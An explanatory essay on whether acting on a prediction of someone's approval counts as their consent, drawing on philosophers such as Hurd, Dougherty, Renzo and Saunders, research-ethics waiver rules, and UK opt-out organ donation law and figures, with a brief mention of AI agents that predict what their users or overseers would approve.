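# Acting on predicted approval instead of asking, and whether it counts as consent

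## Asking for approval and predicting it

A person who wants to do something that affects someone else can ask first, or can predict the answer and act on the prediction. Spouses rely on such predictions when they order for each other in restaurants, and doctors do when they treat unconscious patients. Moral philosophers, medical ethicists and researchers in AI alignment (the study of how to make AI systems act as people intend) have written about how far a good prediction can substitute for an actual answer.

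In an invented example, Ana has to get across town and takes Ben's unlocked bicycle from behind the office without asking. She knows that 95 of 100 colleagues say yes when someone asks to borrow a bicycle, and she knows nothing that sets Ben apart from the rest. He would probably have said yes, but he may be one of the five who say no.

### Four things Ana might say

When Ben finds the bicycle gone, Ana could try to defend herself with any of four sentences that sound alike but mean different things.

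*Elicited approval* is approval that a person gives when asked about the act in question. If someone told Ben "You said yes," they would be claiming that he gave this kind of approval. In this story that is false, since nobody asked him.

Suppose the office manager had emailed everyone to say that from Monday colleagues may borrow any bicycle in the rack unless its owner ties a red tag to it, and Ben left his untagged. A colleague who borrowed it might then tell him, "You saw the notice and didn't object." Silence can be a way of agreeing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, by the bioethicist Nir Eyal, gives the example of a patient who does not protest when a nurse approaches with a syringe. By convention that counts as actual agreement, which philosophers call *tacit consent*. It is less clear whether Ben agreed. He may never have opened the email, and unless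 people in the office generally understand an untagged bicycle as an offer, his silence is at most a clue to what he thinks.

When Ana estimates, without asking, that Ben would approve if she asked, she has a *predicted approval*, which may be right or wrong. The claim that Ben would have said yes is about a conversation that never took place. It can be true even if Ben did nothing that day, and many philosophers have found this suspicious. In *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, Enoch (2017) illustrates their objection by noting that nobody gets a medal just because they would have won under other conditions. He goes on to argue that what a person would have agreed to can still matter.

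Ana's evidence that Ben would have said yes comes from other people's answers. If she knows nothing more about him, 95 percent is a sensible level of confidence, but it doesn't measure how willing Ben is. If she borrowed from all hundred colleagues without asking, she would take five bicycles from people who would have refused, and she wouldn't know which five. Her figure also counts only answers to a request, and someone who cheerfully says yes when asked may still mind finding their bicycle gone.

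Ordinary talk doesn't distinguish asking for approval from predicting it, and neither does the phrase "presumed consent". The Stanford entry separates two readings of the phrase. It can mean that the person presumably did agree, silently, or that they presumably would have agreed if they had been in a position to decide.

### What consent does

If Ben had said yes, he would have released Ana from the duty she owed him to leave his bicycle alone. In *Consent*, Dougherty (2021) calls this permissive consent, meaning consent that releases people from duties. In the examples in Hurd's *The Moral Magic of Consent* (1996), it makes the difference between a theft and a gift, or between a trespass and a dinner party.

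Consent removes one objection to an act, but others can remain. Renzo (2022), in *Defective Normative Powers*, imagines someone who borrows a car, with the owner's consent, to catch a flight. The borrower doesn't wrong the owner by taking the car, but taking it might still be wrong, for example because the trip is unimportant and the owner's family will be stuck without a car for days. An act can also be permissible without consent. Bolinger (2019), in *Moral Risk and Communicating Consent*, points out that a person may take someone's mug without permission if a life depends on it and the owner would be only mildly inconvenienced. Bolinger also notes that bystanders have some reason to help the owner get the mug back if it was taken without consent, but no such reason if the owner agreed.

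A reader asked the website AskPhilosophers whether knowing beyond reasonable doubt that a person wants us to do something is as good as having their consent. Haslanger (2008) answered that in most cases it is not, because people do not always endorse their own desires. In her example, Alice wants to sleep with Bob but disapproves of that desire because he is married, and she does not consent. If Bob pursues her because he knows what she wants, he wrongs her.

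Bolinger makes a related point by imagining a world without consent. In that world, surgery is permissible whenever the patient stably and autonomously wants it, and wrong otherwise, whatever anyone has said. Arnold asks Beth for an operation that he does not strictly need. Beth cannot rely on his request to make the surgery permissible, since he may find out partway through that he did not want it. Beth will then have seriously wronged him and may owe him compensation. On Bolinger's account, consent lets people relieve one another of this kind of risk. Ana has only a prediction, so she is in roughly Beth's position. If she is wrong about what Ben wants, he has done nothing that would shift the responsibility to him.

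Saying yes does not always amount to valid consent. Medical ethics, which has the most developed standards for consent, usually requires that the person have the capacity to decide, have adequate information, and agree voluntarily.

Capacity is the ability to make the decision in question. In many Western jurisdictions, the law presumes that adults have the capacity to make their own medical choices (Hawkins and Charland 2020, *Decision-Making Capacity*).

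Consent has an information condition because people agree to an act under some description. If Ben agrees to a trip to the station, he has not agreed to a week's touring. *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* states the requirement as understanding what one is authorising. How much a doctor must disclose is disputed, and the Stanford entry lists three legal standards: what doctors customarily mention, what a reasonable patient would find pertinent, and what this particular patient would find pertinent. Under the last two, even a doctor who asks for consent has to predict what patients in general, or this patient, would want to know before answering.

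Consent must be voluntary, so agreement under threat does not count. In *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, Enoch (2020) gives the example of a victim who hands a wallet to a robber, even enthusiastically, without giving the robber any right to it. Bolinger adds that the person must have the authority to give the permission. For example, Ben cannot lend out his sister's bicycle.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the case for a demanding consent procedure is stronger when an intervention is riskier, affects a more private part of the body, or involves more controversial values. A routine blood draw needs a far less demanding procedure than an operation, though it is usually still wrong to force a blood draw on a patient who refuses.

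The same conditions complicate predictions. Suppose that Ana is the head of the department and that many of the 95 say yes because they are afraid to refuse her. Her forecast would be just as accurate, but many of the answers it predicted would not be voluntary. If she had asked Ben, his yes might not have been voluntary either.

### Where a prediction comes from

Ana's prediction rests on what other people say. It could have rested on Ben's own record, or on something he left undone.

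A person's past choices are the most direct evidence of what they would approve. *Impersonal Default Rules vs. Active Choices vs. Personalized Default Rules* (Sunstein, 2012) describes travel websites that remember where a customer likes to sit and offer that seat next time. The evidence is stronger when the past choice is closer to the new one. If Ben lent Ana the bicycle last Tuesday, that is strong evidence that he would let her borrow it today, while his once lending her an umbrella is only weak evidence. Sunstein expects companies to rely on less similar choices too, for instance by using a customer's privacy choices in health insurance to infer what the same customer would choose elsewhere.

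In one experiment, people's earlier answers predicted their approval much better than demographic facts such as education did, at least for similar items. Norval and Henderson (2019), in *Automating dynamic consent decisions for the processing of social media data*, showed items from their own Facebook profiles to 67 UK-based adults who said they used social media for health purposes. For each item, the participants said whether it would be appropriate to share it with a given audience, such as researchers, clinicians or the general public. They gave 4,660 answers and approved of sharing in 53.1 percent of them. A statistical model that predicted the answers from the type of item, the audience and demographic facts scored 0.061 on a measure of fit where zero means no better than assuming the average for everyone. The researchers then set aside a fifth of each person's answers, calculated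 how often the person had approved of sharing in that fifth, and added this rate to the model. The score rose to 0.286. The study did not follow people over months, so it doesn't show how quickly earlier answers become less reliable as a guide.

Inaction is a second kind of evidence, but what it suggests depends on the *default*, which is what happens if a person makes no choice. Under an opt-out rule the act goes ahead unless the person objects, while under an opt-in rule it goes ahead only if the person agrees. The office manager's email set up an opt-out rule for bicycles. Sunstein uses the example of an institution that wants to share records of the websites people visit. Many people will ignore the question however the institution puts it, so their records will be shared under an opt-out rule but not under an opt-in rule. The same inaction would make a person look willing in the first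 case and unwilling in the second.

People may make content public without approving of every use of it. In Norval and Henderson's study, participants judged 41.2 percent of their public photo albums and notes unsuitable for sharing with the audience they were asked about. When that audience was researchers, the figure was 35.7 percent, so assuming that public content was available for research would have been wrong about a third of the time.

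When nobody has a record of the person, predictions have to rely on statistics about other people, though in practice designers often combine sources. Norval and Henderson describe a system by Hutton and Henderson that asks a person a series of questions about sharing data and compares the answers with everyone else's. Once the answers match the common pattern, the system stops asking and fills in the rest, but it keeps asking people whose answers don't match.

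### Why nobody asked

Ana could have walked up one flight of stairs and asked Ben. Her case would look different if he had been on a plane, and different again if he had been lying unconscious by the bicycle rack and she had needed the bicycle to fetch help.

Sometimes asking is impossible. Enoch cites an example from the philosopher Tom Dougherty, in which someone gently touches a sleeping train passenger to wake them at the last stop. Nobody can ask a sleeper's permission to wake them. The case troubles almost nobody because the stakes are tiny and nearly everyone would agree to be woken.

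More often, asking is possible but takes a lot of work. Researchers who study online conversations may have thousands of accounts to contact. Asking can also burden the people who have to answer. Norval and Henderson warn of "consent fatigue", in which repeated requests wear participants down until some drop out. Sunstein gives the everyday example that few phone buyers would want to choose every setting before they could use the phone.

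Sometimes asking is merely inconvenient. The line between inconvenience and a real burden is blurred, but institutions that review research have to draw it. Canada's national research ethics policy, in TCPS 2's *The Consent Process* (2022), lets researchers alter the consent requirements if, among other things, they satisfy an ethics board that the research question would otherwise be "impossible, impracticable" or inappropriate to address. The considerations in the IWK Research Ethics Board's *Impracticability Guide* (2023), written for a Canadian hospital, include whether there are "concrete and substantial obstacles rather than mere inconvenience" to seeking out each participant, and whether the request itself might harm participants' well-being. In the United States, under Prisma Health's *Consent Waiver Guidance*, reviewers should not judge practicability solely by convenience, cost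 or speed, and trouble in collecting consent is not enough, because the research itself must be impracticable without the waiver.

These rules are for proceeding without consent, so a researcher who meets them has a waiver, not agreement. They also guard against Ana avoiding the question because Ben could say no, a motive she might not admit to.

### Three settings

In medicine, the person often cannot answer. In some countries, doctors can remove organs after death unless the person registered an objection. In emergencies, doctors treat unconscious patients when there is no time to find out what they would want. For patients who can no longer make decisions, researchers have proposed statistical tools that predict which treatment they would choose, based on the choices of similar people.

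Default settings, such as those for pension enrolment or data sharing, affect people who could say what they want but aren't asked. Companies could go further and buy goods for customers based on predictions of what they would want. In *Choosing Not to Choose*, Sunstein (2014) asked people about this "predictive shopping" and found that most preferred to choose for themselves.

AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on someone's behalf, may have to choose many times in a single task between asking for approval and predicting it. Some researchers have proposed agents that choose what their overseer, the person whose judgement they are to follow, would approve. Norval and Henderson report that others have proposed software agents that predict a user's decisions about consent.

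Each setting, like the bicycle case, raises two separate questions. The first is whether acting on the prediction counts as acting with the person's consent. The second is whether, if it doesn't, it can still be legitimate, as taking a stranger's mug to save a life is.

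## Whether consent is an act or a state of mind

Imagine that Ben saw Ana rushing between buildings and decided she could use his bicycle if she needed it. He told nobody, and Ana later took it without knowing what he had decided.

Whether Ben consented depends on what consent is. On an *attitudinal* account, consent is a state of mind, so Ben consented the moment he decided. On a *performative* or *communicative* account, consent is an act that others can observe, so he did not consent. *Hybrid* accounts require both the decision and the act, so he did not consent on those either. This matters for prediction because a forecast can be evidence of someone's existing state of mind, but it cannot substitute for an act they have not performed.

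### Consent as a decision

Hurd (2005), in *Was the Frog Prince Sexually Molested?*, argues for the attitudinal view that consent is a mental state. She reasons that consent can change what others may do because it expresses the autonomy of the person who gives it, and that autonomous choices are mental states, so consent must be one too. Alexander (2014), in *The Ontology of Consent*, describes that state as waiving one's objection to an act. A nod or a signature is only evidence of the waiver, though having or lacking that evidence affects how much blame a person deserves for going ahead.

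Alexander supports this with an analogy to abandoned property, which Dougherty (2019) quotes and disputes in *Consent, Communication, and Abandonment*. Jane leaves her unreliable lawn mower in her driveway, intending never to claim it again. Jim takes it, believing it is still hers. He has attempted theft but not committed it, because the mower no longer belonged to anyone. Alexander argues that if owners can give up property just by deciding to, they can give up an objection in the same way.

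Hurd and Alexander disagree about which mental state consent is. Hurd argued that to consent is to intend that the other person do the act. Alexander (1996) replied in *The Moral Magic of Consent (II)* that nobody can intend someone else's act, and that people who give permission are often relieved when it isn't used. For example, Ben might let Ana take the bicycle while hoping that she walks.

Predicting that someone wants something is therefore not enough to predict that they consent to it. In Haslanger's example, Alice wanted Bob without consenting, and for the same reason Renzo thinks a device that detected other people's desires would be of little use for consent. He then imagines a second device that lights up when someone waives a claim, such as the claim that others not take their car. Once the light comes on, he sees no clear reason why taking the car would be wrong, even though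 the owner has not tried to tell anyone. On the attitudinal view, then, a good enough instrument could replace asking, as long as it detected decisions rather than wishes.

Some philosophers think this leaves out part of what consent is for. Consent may give people control over what others do to them, but *Consent, Interaction, and the Value of Shared Understanding* argues that how people secure that control also matters to their relationships. Two friends who read each other's lights would have that control without ever having to interact to get it.

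### Consent as something done

Dougherty defended the communicative view in a 2015 article, *Yes Means Yes*, by comparing consent, which removes a duty, with promising, which creates one. In an example quoted in Philosophical Disquisitions' *Why Communication is Needed for Consent* (2016), Paula and Tim agree that he may use her car while she is away and that he will water her plants. It would be odd if Paula could give her consent silently while Tim had to speak to make his promise.

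Dougherty argues that promises need communication because people have to be able to rely on them. People can rely on a promise only if both parties know what the promisor owes and each knows that the other knows, which philosophers call common knowledge. Consent lets people touch one another, alter one another's property or share a resource, and they can do so safely only if both know that the usual duty no longer applies. Philosophical Disquisitions points out that this shows communication is the most reliable way to reach common knowledge, but not that it is the only way. Renzo also doubts that the comparison with promises can settle anything, because starting from promises leads to the communicative view and starting from abandonment leads to the attitudinal one, so each side assumes its answer when it chooses its analogy.

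In *Permissive Consent*, Manson (2016) bases his argument on what a consenting person is trying to do. When a colonel orders an attack, he intends the soldiers to have a duty because they recognise that he is giving them one. He can do this with a shout, a wave or a coded phrase, but not just by thinking it. Consent changes other people's reasons in the same way. A patient who agrees to an operation intends the surgeon to be free to operate because the surgeon recognises that she is giving permission. She cannot coherently attempt this through an act that nobody else could recognise. Manson compares consenting only in thought to betting on a horse in one's head without placing the bet.

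The other person doesn't have to recognize the consent for it to count. If an owner leaves a note offering her motorbike to a friend, and the friend takes the bike without seeing the note, Manson thinks the friend is blameworthy but, because the owner wrote the note, does not wrong her.

On this view, a prediction that someone would consent is not consent, however accurate it is. If Ana is certain that Ben would promise to help her move house on Saturday, but she never asks him, he breaks no promise by not helping. Likewise, if she is certain that he would lend her his bicycle, but she never asks him, she does not have his permission to take it.

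Hybrid accounts require both the act and the inner decision, so that nobody loses a right through an act they did not mean. Bolinger objects that this brings back a problem communication was supposed to solve. A surgeon can see a signature but not the decision behind it, so she can never be sure she has permission. Bolinger therefore holds that communicating consent is enough even when the speaker doesn't mean it, as long as people in the community know what the behaviour communicates and can avoid it without much trouble. On this view, someone who absent-mindedly tells a flatmate to borrow the car for the weekend has given permission.

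Others worry that the outward acts that count as consent may not match closely enough what people want. De Wispelaere (2012), in *Tacitly opting out of organ donation*, proposes that acts of consent should at least be "minimally approval-tracking", meaning that the chance that a person who performs the act wants the result should exceed some threshold, such as 50 percent. Predictions would then help decide which acts should count as consent, but someone would still have to perform the act.

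The accounts give different answers in the two middle cases below.

| What happened | Attitudinal | Performative | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben told Ana yes and meant it | Consent | Consent | Consent |
| Ben decided that she could take it and told nobody | Consent | No consent | No consent |
| Ben told her yes without inwardly waiving his objection | No consent | Consent | No consent |
| Ben had not thought about it but would have said yes | No consent | No consent | No consent |

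Ana's original case is in the bottom row. The attitudinal answer there needs defending, since that account seemed to give prediction its best chance.

### What Ana's figure predicts

Many of the colleagues who say yes had probably never considered lending their bicycle until someone asked. Suppose that ten of the hundred have already privately decided that anyone at the office may ride their bicycle, 85 would decide to agree only when asked, and five would refuse. Ana's forecast of their answers would be right 95 times in 100. Yet only ten owners would have waived anything by the time she reached the rack, and a more accurate forecast would not change that number.

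An attitudinal theorist could try to count the 85 too. People hold many attitudes they are not thinking about. Ben, for example, still trusts his sister while he sleeps. But being disposed to form an attitude is different from already having it. Manson reports that Alexander speaks of a mental state but means an act of waiving, not a condition or disposition that might befall a person. Rees and Ichikawa (2024), in *Sexual Agency and Sexual Wrongs*, likewise think that if consent is an attitude, it is closer to a mental act than to something people undergo.

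The legal scholar Peter Westen allows more ways to have the attitude. As Hurd reports his view, a person can desire an act, prefer it in the circumstances, or be so indifferent that they are willing to leave it to others. Ben might well be indifferent about his bicycle. But Westen also requires the person to appreciate what the act is, and it is hard to see how someone could do that for an act that had never crossed his mind, unless he had adopted a general policy that covered it.

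Another reason not to treat readiness to agree as agreement is that doing so would leave Ben with nothing to decide. If he had already consented just because he would say yes, Ana would only learn by asking that she already had permission. His answer might also depend on how she asked, why she needed the bicycle and whether he was about to leave.

A prediction can sometimes be about an attitude the person already has. Gerver (2020), in *Inferring Consent Without Communication*, argues that consent requires common knowledge but that people can sometimes infer it from facts about the world, without communicating. In her example, which Renzo discusses, a hurricane threatens the porch of a man who is abroad, and his neighbour Katya can save it only by entering his property. He has heard about the storm but cannot contact her. Since people generally care about their porches, Katya can infer that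 he has decided to let her in, or at least would like to, and that he expects her to infer this.

Unlike Ben, the man abroad has had an occasion to decide. Even so, Renzo denies that Katya's inference secures the man's full consent. If he had decided on a whim to keep her out, she would have drawn the same conclusion, because her evidence was about people and their porches in general. Renzo thinks consensual behaviour has to respond to what the person has actually decided, through some sign of the decision. He would insist on this even if inferences like Katya's proved more accurate in the long run, because he thinks autonomy is primarily to be respected in each case rather than maximised across many. Katya may still be right to save the porch without the man's full consent.

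This test is demanding, and a reader who cares mainly about getting people's wishes right may reject it. But it does identify a real weakness in Ana's evidence, because her figure is the same for the colleagues who have already decided to lend as for the five who would refuse. Renzo allows that partners, siblings and close friends can sometimes read a decision in each other's behaviour before anyone tries to communicate it. A prediction of that kind does better on this test because it would have been different if the person had decided otherwise.

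### Good evidence and a wronged owner

Even strong evidence of consent is different from consent. In *O'Brien v. Cunard Steamship Co.*, an 1891 Massachusetts case that Hurd discusses, a woman joined a line of newly arrived immigrants receiving smallpox vaccinations. She held out her arm without realising that the doctor was about to inject her. In Hurd's view, the doctor deserves to be excused because he had no reasonable basis for thinking that she objected, but he still violated her rights because she had not chosen the injection.

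Bolinger reaches a similar verdict about a different case, although she does not think that consent always requires an inner state. A nurse hands a doctor a consent form that appears to be signed by the patient and says that he saw the patient sign it. There has been a mix-up, and the patient neither signed the form nor wants the surgery. Bolinger concludes that the doctor is blameless if she operates, but that she wrongs the patient and owes her compensation.

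On both accounts, Ana could have excellent evidence and still wrong Ben. It is less clear that she would be blameless, because the doctor had specific evidence about what this patient had done, while Ana knew only what other people tend to say. Bolinger adds that when a mistake would be serious and would fall mostly on the other person, nobody may rely on a weak signal if a much stronger one is easy to get. Her example is someone who takes friendliness and apparent flirting as a sign of willingness when they could ask. Borrowing a bicycle involves far lower stakes, but Ana could easily have asked Ben, who was one flight of stairs away.

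Hurd considers a man who has sex with a woman who welcomes it but has done nothing to show this. He is culpable because he knows that she may not be consenting, but Hurd thinks he should be guilty of an attempted crime at most. On Hurd's account, whether he wronged the woman depends on what she had chosen, even though how much to blame him depends on what he had reason to believe.

### Willingness that nobody announces

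Attitudinal theorists object that if consent requires an outward act, private willingness has no effect. Hurd's hardest case, as Manson describes it, is a severely disabled person who cannot communicate. If consent must be outward, this person can never permit anyone to do anything, however firmly they decide. Renzo imagines a parent who watches on a security camera as an estranged son reaches for money in the parent's car. The parent cannot contact him but decides to let him have it, so that he will not become a thief. Renzo thinks that the power to do this is valuable and that the parent has really consented. He calls the consent defective, because the son was not responding to it. The parent has no further claim against the son, but the son may still have reason to apologise or explain himself.

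Dougherty answers that people need control over when their willingness takes effect. In one example, Ian messages Harriet that she left her scarf at his party. She decides that it isn't worth the trip and that she will abandon the scarf, but she doesn't reply. Later she thinks that she was being lazy and asks for it back. The scarf still seems to be hers. Abandonment is final, so if her decision alone had been enough to give up the scarf, she would now be asking Ian for a favour. Dougherty concludes that owners can change their minds until their behaviour shows what they have decided.

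The scarf example is a better argument about abandonment than about consent. People can usually withdraw consent, and Renzo notes that they may also change their minds just after communicating it. An attitudinal theorist can let Ben reverse a private decision as easily as he made it, but the decision would count as consent until he did. If he decided at nine to lend the bicycle, Ana took it at half past nine, and he reconsidered at ten, he could not complain that she took it without his consent. On the communicative view, he could hold the decision for that hour without permitting anything. That freedom matters little for a bicycle and much more for surgery or sex. Treating a prediction as consent would take away more than this hour, because Ben's willingness would take effect before he had decided anything.

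Private willingness still matters on Dougherty's view. He describes two shy people who each want to have sex and would each forgo any complaint, but who do nothing to show it. He thinks it is impermissible for them to go ahead, but far less serious than sex against someone's will. The same reasoning would apply to Ana. She did Ben a smaller wrong if he was willing than if he was not, and her forecast makes it more likely that he was.

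One account may not fit every kind of consent. Dougherty suggests that the ethics of lending property may depend partly on local conventions, while sexual rights seem largely the same everywhere. *The Case for Consent Pluralism* argues that neither mental states, nor behaviour, nor a hybrid of the two is the only thing that can turn a prohibition into a permission. An office could adopt a convention that anyone may take a bicycle whose owner would probably agree. Ana would then do nothing wrong by its rules if she took Ben's bicycle, but only because owning a bicycle there would give him less control over it, and he would still not have consented.

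## Silence under an opt-out rule

Under the office manager's red-tag rule, Ana may not have to predict anything. If leaving a bicycle untagged is a way of agreeing to lend it, then Ben has agreed, and she only has to check that his bicycle has no tag. Opt-out laws for organ donation work similarly. Some of their defenders hold that a person who knew the rule and did not object really did consent. Others often describe these laws as presuming consent, which makes them sound like predictions about what the dead would have wanted.

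### From the register to the operating theatre

England's opt-out law took effect on 20 May 2020. According to NHS Blood and Transplant's *Opt out legislation reports*, Wales had made the change in December 2015, and Scotland followed in March 2021 and Northern Ireland in June 2023.

The process starts with a UK-wide register kept by NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body responsible for organ donation. Its online form, *Register or update your decision*, lets people choose to donate all, some or none of their organs and tissue, and anyone who cannot use the form can phone instead. People in England can also tell their relatives what they want, or appoint someone to decide for them.

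A person who does none of this may come under what English law calls deemed consent. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Potential Donor Audit* lists the criteria. The person must have been at least 18, lived in England for more than 12 months, and had the capacity to understand deemed consent for a significant period before dying. The criteria do not require the person to have received a notice about the law or known that it existed.

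Few deaths make donation possible. In the year to March 2025, the audit covered 35,467 deaths in UK intensive care units and emergency departments. Staff discussed donation with the families or representatives of 2,911 eligible patients, obtained agreement in 1,713 cases, and recovered organs from 1,398 people. They consult the family even when the patient never objected, and they do not go ahead without the family's support. *Opt-Out to the Rescue* (Midtgaard and Albertsen, 2021) calls this a soft opt-out system. Under a hard opt-out system, which is rarer, nobody consults the family once the law deems the patient to have consented.

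Scotland's law uses the term "deemed authorisation" instead of "consent", and it applies from the age of 16. In both Scotland and England, a patient who told relatives "no" is outside the scheme. In England, a spoken "yes" also counts as a decision, so deemed consent does not apply. In Scotland, a patient who only said "yes" aloud is still treated as a case of deemed authorisation, just like one who said nothing. Families agreed in 63 percent of Scottish conversations and 59 percent of English ones in 2024/25. Those rates are not adjusted for differences between the patients, so they are weak evidence about the effect of the law's wording.

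At the end of March 2025, the UK register held about 28.4 million decisions to donate (about 42 percent of the population) and 2.7 million refusals (about 4 percent), according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *Summary of donor and transplant activity*. More than half the population, including most children, had recorded neither. The table shows the outcome of conversations with families. Its figures for the later year come from NHS Blood and Transplant (2026).

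| UK | 2024/25 | 2025/26 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations that ended in consent | 59% | 57% |
| Cases of deemed consent or authorisation | 1,003 | 1,092 |
| Families who declined in those cases | 520 (52%) | 602 (55%) |
| Families who overruled a known decision to donate | 173 | 167 |

The overall consent rate was 69 percent in 2020/21. In 2024/25, 87 percent of families agreed to donation when the patient had recorded a decision to donate, but only 48 percent agreed when the patient had recorded no decision. Part of the gap may exist because people who register probably tend to have relatives who also favour donation. Families also sometimes refuse for reasons other than the patient's wishes. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Ethnic minority organ donations increase* reports that 23 percent of the ethnic minority families who declined said that their relative had decided against donating, and another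 23 percent said that the process took too long.

In August 2026, NHS Blood and Transplant asked a million more people to register as donors by the end of the year, so that their families could be certain of their wishes. It runs the opt-out system, but it evidently does not expect families to accept a person's silence as showing what that person wanted.

### Why silence might count as consent

In *Opt-out, mandated choice and informed consent*, Saunders (2023) distinguishes an opt-out rule from presuming consent. He imagines an opt-in country where 99 percent of people have signed up as donors. A surgeon there removes a patient's organs without checking the register, because the patient had almost certainly agreed. The surgeon wrongly presumes consent, even though the rule is opt-in. Ana did much the same when she relied on her 95 percent figure.

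Saunders (2012), in *Opt-out organ donation without presumptions*, argues that an opt-out rule does not need to presume consent. He takes the performative view, on which consent is an action. A person has either performed that action or not, so it makes no sense to presume it from their attitudes. Saunders (2016), in *Understanding (and) consent*, adds that no act is naturally an act of consent. The state can decide that people consent by carrying a donor card or signing a register, or by not registering an objection. Under an opt-out rule, given the right background conditions, people who stay silent have consented, so nobody has to guess what they would have said.

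Meetings often use an opt-out rule. A chair says next week's session will start at nine unless anyone objects, and then waits. If nobody speaks, the members have agreed to nine, and the chair did not have to estimate how many of them like early starts. But their silence would mean much less if the chair had mumbled, moved on before anyone could answer, or was known to punish people who objected.

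The conditions for organ donation are similar. Saunders's main condition is that the public be widely aware of the system. He also expects registering an objection to be "relatively easy and costless". Objecting is easy in England, where a short form or a phone call is enough. People also need time to object, and the 12-month residence rule gives newcomers some. Awareness is harder to secure. Some critics argued that the coronavirus pandemic overshadowed the change to an opt-out rule in May 2020, so many people missed it. Saunders accepts that, if so, the change may have been problematic, but he blames its timing and not the rule itself.

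Some countries do more to make sure people know about the rule. The Netherlands writes to every individual, and Midtgaard and Albertsen note that many more people there registered a preference in the six months before the country switched to opting out. Such a notice leads many people to answer and makes the silence of the rest more informative.

An opt-out law may meet none of these conditions. The Institute of Medicine's *Organ Donation* (2006) describes American state laws that let medical examiners remove corneas during autopsies unless someone had objected. Examiners generally had no duty to tell the family. In one Florida case, relatives were in a nearby room while an examiner's office took the corneas. The state's supreme court upheld the law in 1986, but it is hard to see how anyone's silence in that case could have been consent.

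### Whether people know what their silence does

In *Opt-out and consent*, MacKay (2015) argues that opt-out policies do not secure people's actual consent and so do not respect their right to decide what happens to their organs. He is responding to Saunders and to Michael Gill, who thinks such policies can respect autonomy without actual consent. MacKay accepts that silence can be valid consent, but thinks the person must understand what their silence does, and he points to evidence that the public knows little about organ donation. He does not conclude that countries should repeal their opt-out laws, because other considerations might outweigh the lack of consent.

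Saunders replies by distinguishing the claim that a person who does not understand has not consented at all, which he thinks MacKay holds, from the weaker claim that such a person has not validly consented. He rejects the stronger claim, since someone who signs a form without reading it has still signed it. He also has doubts about the weaker one.

This reply works better for signatures than for silence. Someone who signs a form must at least have noticed it. But if Ben never opened the office manager's email, leaving his bicycle untagged on Monday, as he did every other day, was not a response to the rule. Similarly, someone who has never heard of the donation law behaves exactly like someone who has thought about it and is content to donate. Silence seems to be an act only when the person is aware of the rule, though they may not need to fully understand organ donation.

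In his 2023 article, Saunders compares opting out with mandated choice, the alternative that many critics prefer, in which the law requires everyone to state a decision. Its supporters do not always explain how the state would enforce this, but Saunders assumes a real penalty, such as a fine, for people who fail to choose. Critics of opting out say that mandated choice secures informed consent. Saunders answers that people who must tick a box may tick it without thinking, as they do with website cookies. Supporters of mandated choice therefore call for a large public education campaign. Saunders argues that if such a campaign can inform people well enough for a ticked box to count as consent, it can do the same for silence under an opt-out rule.

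He imagines people receiving the same letter and form under both systems. Everyone must return the form under mandated choice, but only those who want to opt out must return it under an opt-out rule. Someone who objects to donation therefore has to do the same thing in both systems, while someone who is willing is spared the trouble under the opt-out rule.

Saunders argues that it would be unfair to fine people for ignoring a duty they had never heard of, so supporters of mandated choice must already believe that letters and campaigns can reach everyone. This is in reply to the possible objection that fines would draw people's attention to the question in a way letters do not.

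That is a good answer to anyone who defends mandated choice by assuming a well-informed public. It is a weaker answer to MacKay, because no campaign reaches everyone, and the two systems treat the people it misses differently. Under mandated choice, someone who never sees the letter may get a fine, which they can dispute, and a cautious state would not take their organs. Under an opt-out rule, the same person becomes a donor unless the family steps in, and nobody can correct the mistake afterwards. Saunders shows that an opt-out system can obtain informed consent from most people, but the surgeon still has only a general reason to think that any particular silent patient knew about the rule.

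### Doing nothing and not meaning it

Suppose a woman knows about the law, dislikes the thought of donating and keeps meaning to opt out, but dies before she does. On Saunders's view she has consented, because she knew what her inaction meant and could easily have objected. On the attitudinal and hybrid accounts she has not, because she never waived her objection. In his reply, *Tacitly opting out of organ donation*, De Wispelaere proposed that acts of consent should track approval. He thinks Saunders's view goes too far in holding that the act settles the matter whatever the person intended. He also suggests that the better of two consent procedures is the one that more closely tracks what people want.

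Saunders (2012), in *Opt-out donation and tacit consent*, answers that acts of consent may not need to track approval, and that opt-out systems can track it anyway. The second claim depends on how many of the silent people approve. In the years before the change in the law, the UK's Organ Donation Taskforce put public support for donation at between 65 and 90 percent. If 100 people divided as the present register does, 42 would have said yes, 4 would have said no and 54 would be silent. If 90 of the 100 were willing to donate, 48 of the silent 54 would be willing, or 89 percent. If only 65 were willing, 23 of the 54 would be, or 43 percent, which is below the 50 percent threshold that De Wispelaere offers as an example.

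This calculation is rough because it combines old surveys with recent registrations, and the register's percentages include children in the population. But it shows why general support for donation overstates support among people who stay silent, since many willing people have already registered and are no longer in that group. The surveys may also exaggerate support because, as *Normative Consent Is Not Consent* (Manson, 2013) points out, it is easy to favour something in a survey that commits you to nothing.

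People who stay silent also cannot agree to donate some organs but not others. Williams and Manson (2022), in *Take My Kidneys But Not My Corneas*, report that 15 percent of registered UK donors exclude at least one organ or tissue, and that 10 percent exclude their corneas. People who fill in the form see these options, but those who don't may never learn that they exist. Williams and Manson think this threatens the legitimacy of a law that presumes consent, because such a law appeals to what people want. If the law instead makes silence count as consent, they see a smaller problem, that the system reflects people's preferences less well than promised. Even then, it is unclear what a silent person has agreed to donate, since consent to donating kidneys is not consent to donating corneas.

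### Consent that a person ought to give

Saunders has also defended opt-out donation with an argument that does not depend on what silent people know or want. He took the idea from David Estlund, a political philosopher who tried to explain how a government could have authority over citizens who never agreed to it.

Some agreements, such as those made under threat, have no force, and Estlund asks why the same should not be true of some refusals. As Manson retells his example, a plane has crashed, and an experienced flight attendant tells the uninjured passengers that they can save the others if they do as she says. One passenger refuses to accept her authority. Estlund thinks this refusal is wrong and therefore has no force, so the passenger must follow her instructions just as if he had agreed to. Estlund calls this *normative consent*.

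In 2010, Saunders applied the idea to organ donation, arguing that most people have a duty to agree to donate after death because it is little or no burden to them and can save several lives. If it would be wrong for them to withhold consent, the lack of it does not matter, and doctors may proceed as if they had given it. The argument would apply even if most people would have refused when asked, because it relies on their duty to consent rather than a prediction that they would.

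In Estlund's plane example, even an explicit refusal has no effect. Saunders disregards only silence, and he would honour the refusal of anyone who opts out. Some people have good reasons to refuse, such as religious convictions. Saunders compares those with bad reasons to someone who lets a child drown to keep their clothes dry, but he thinks they still have a right to refuse medical interventions.

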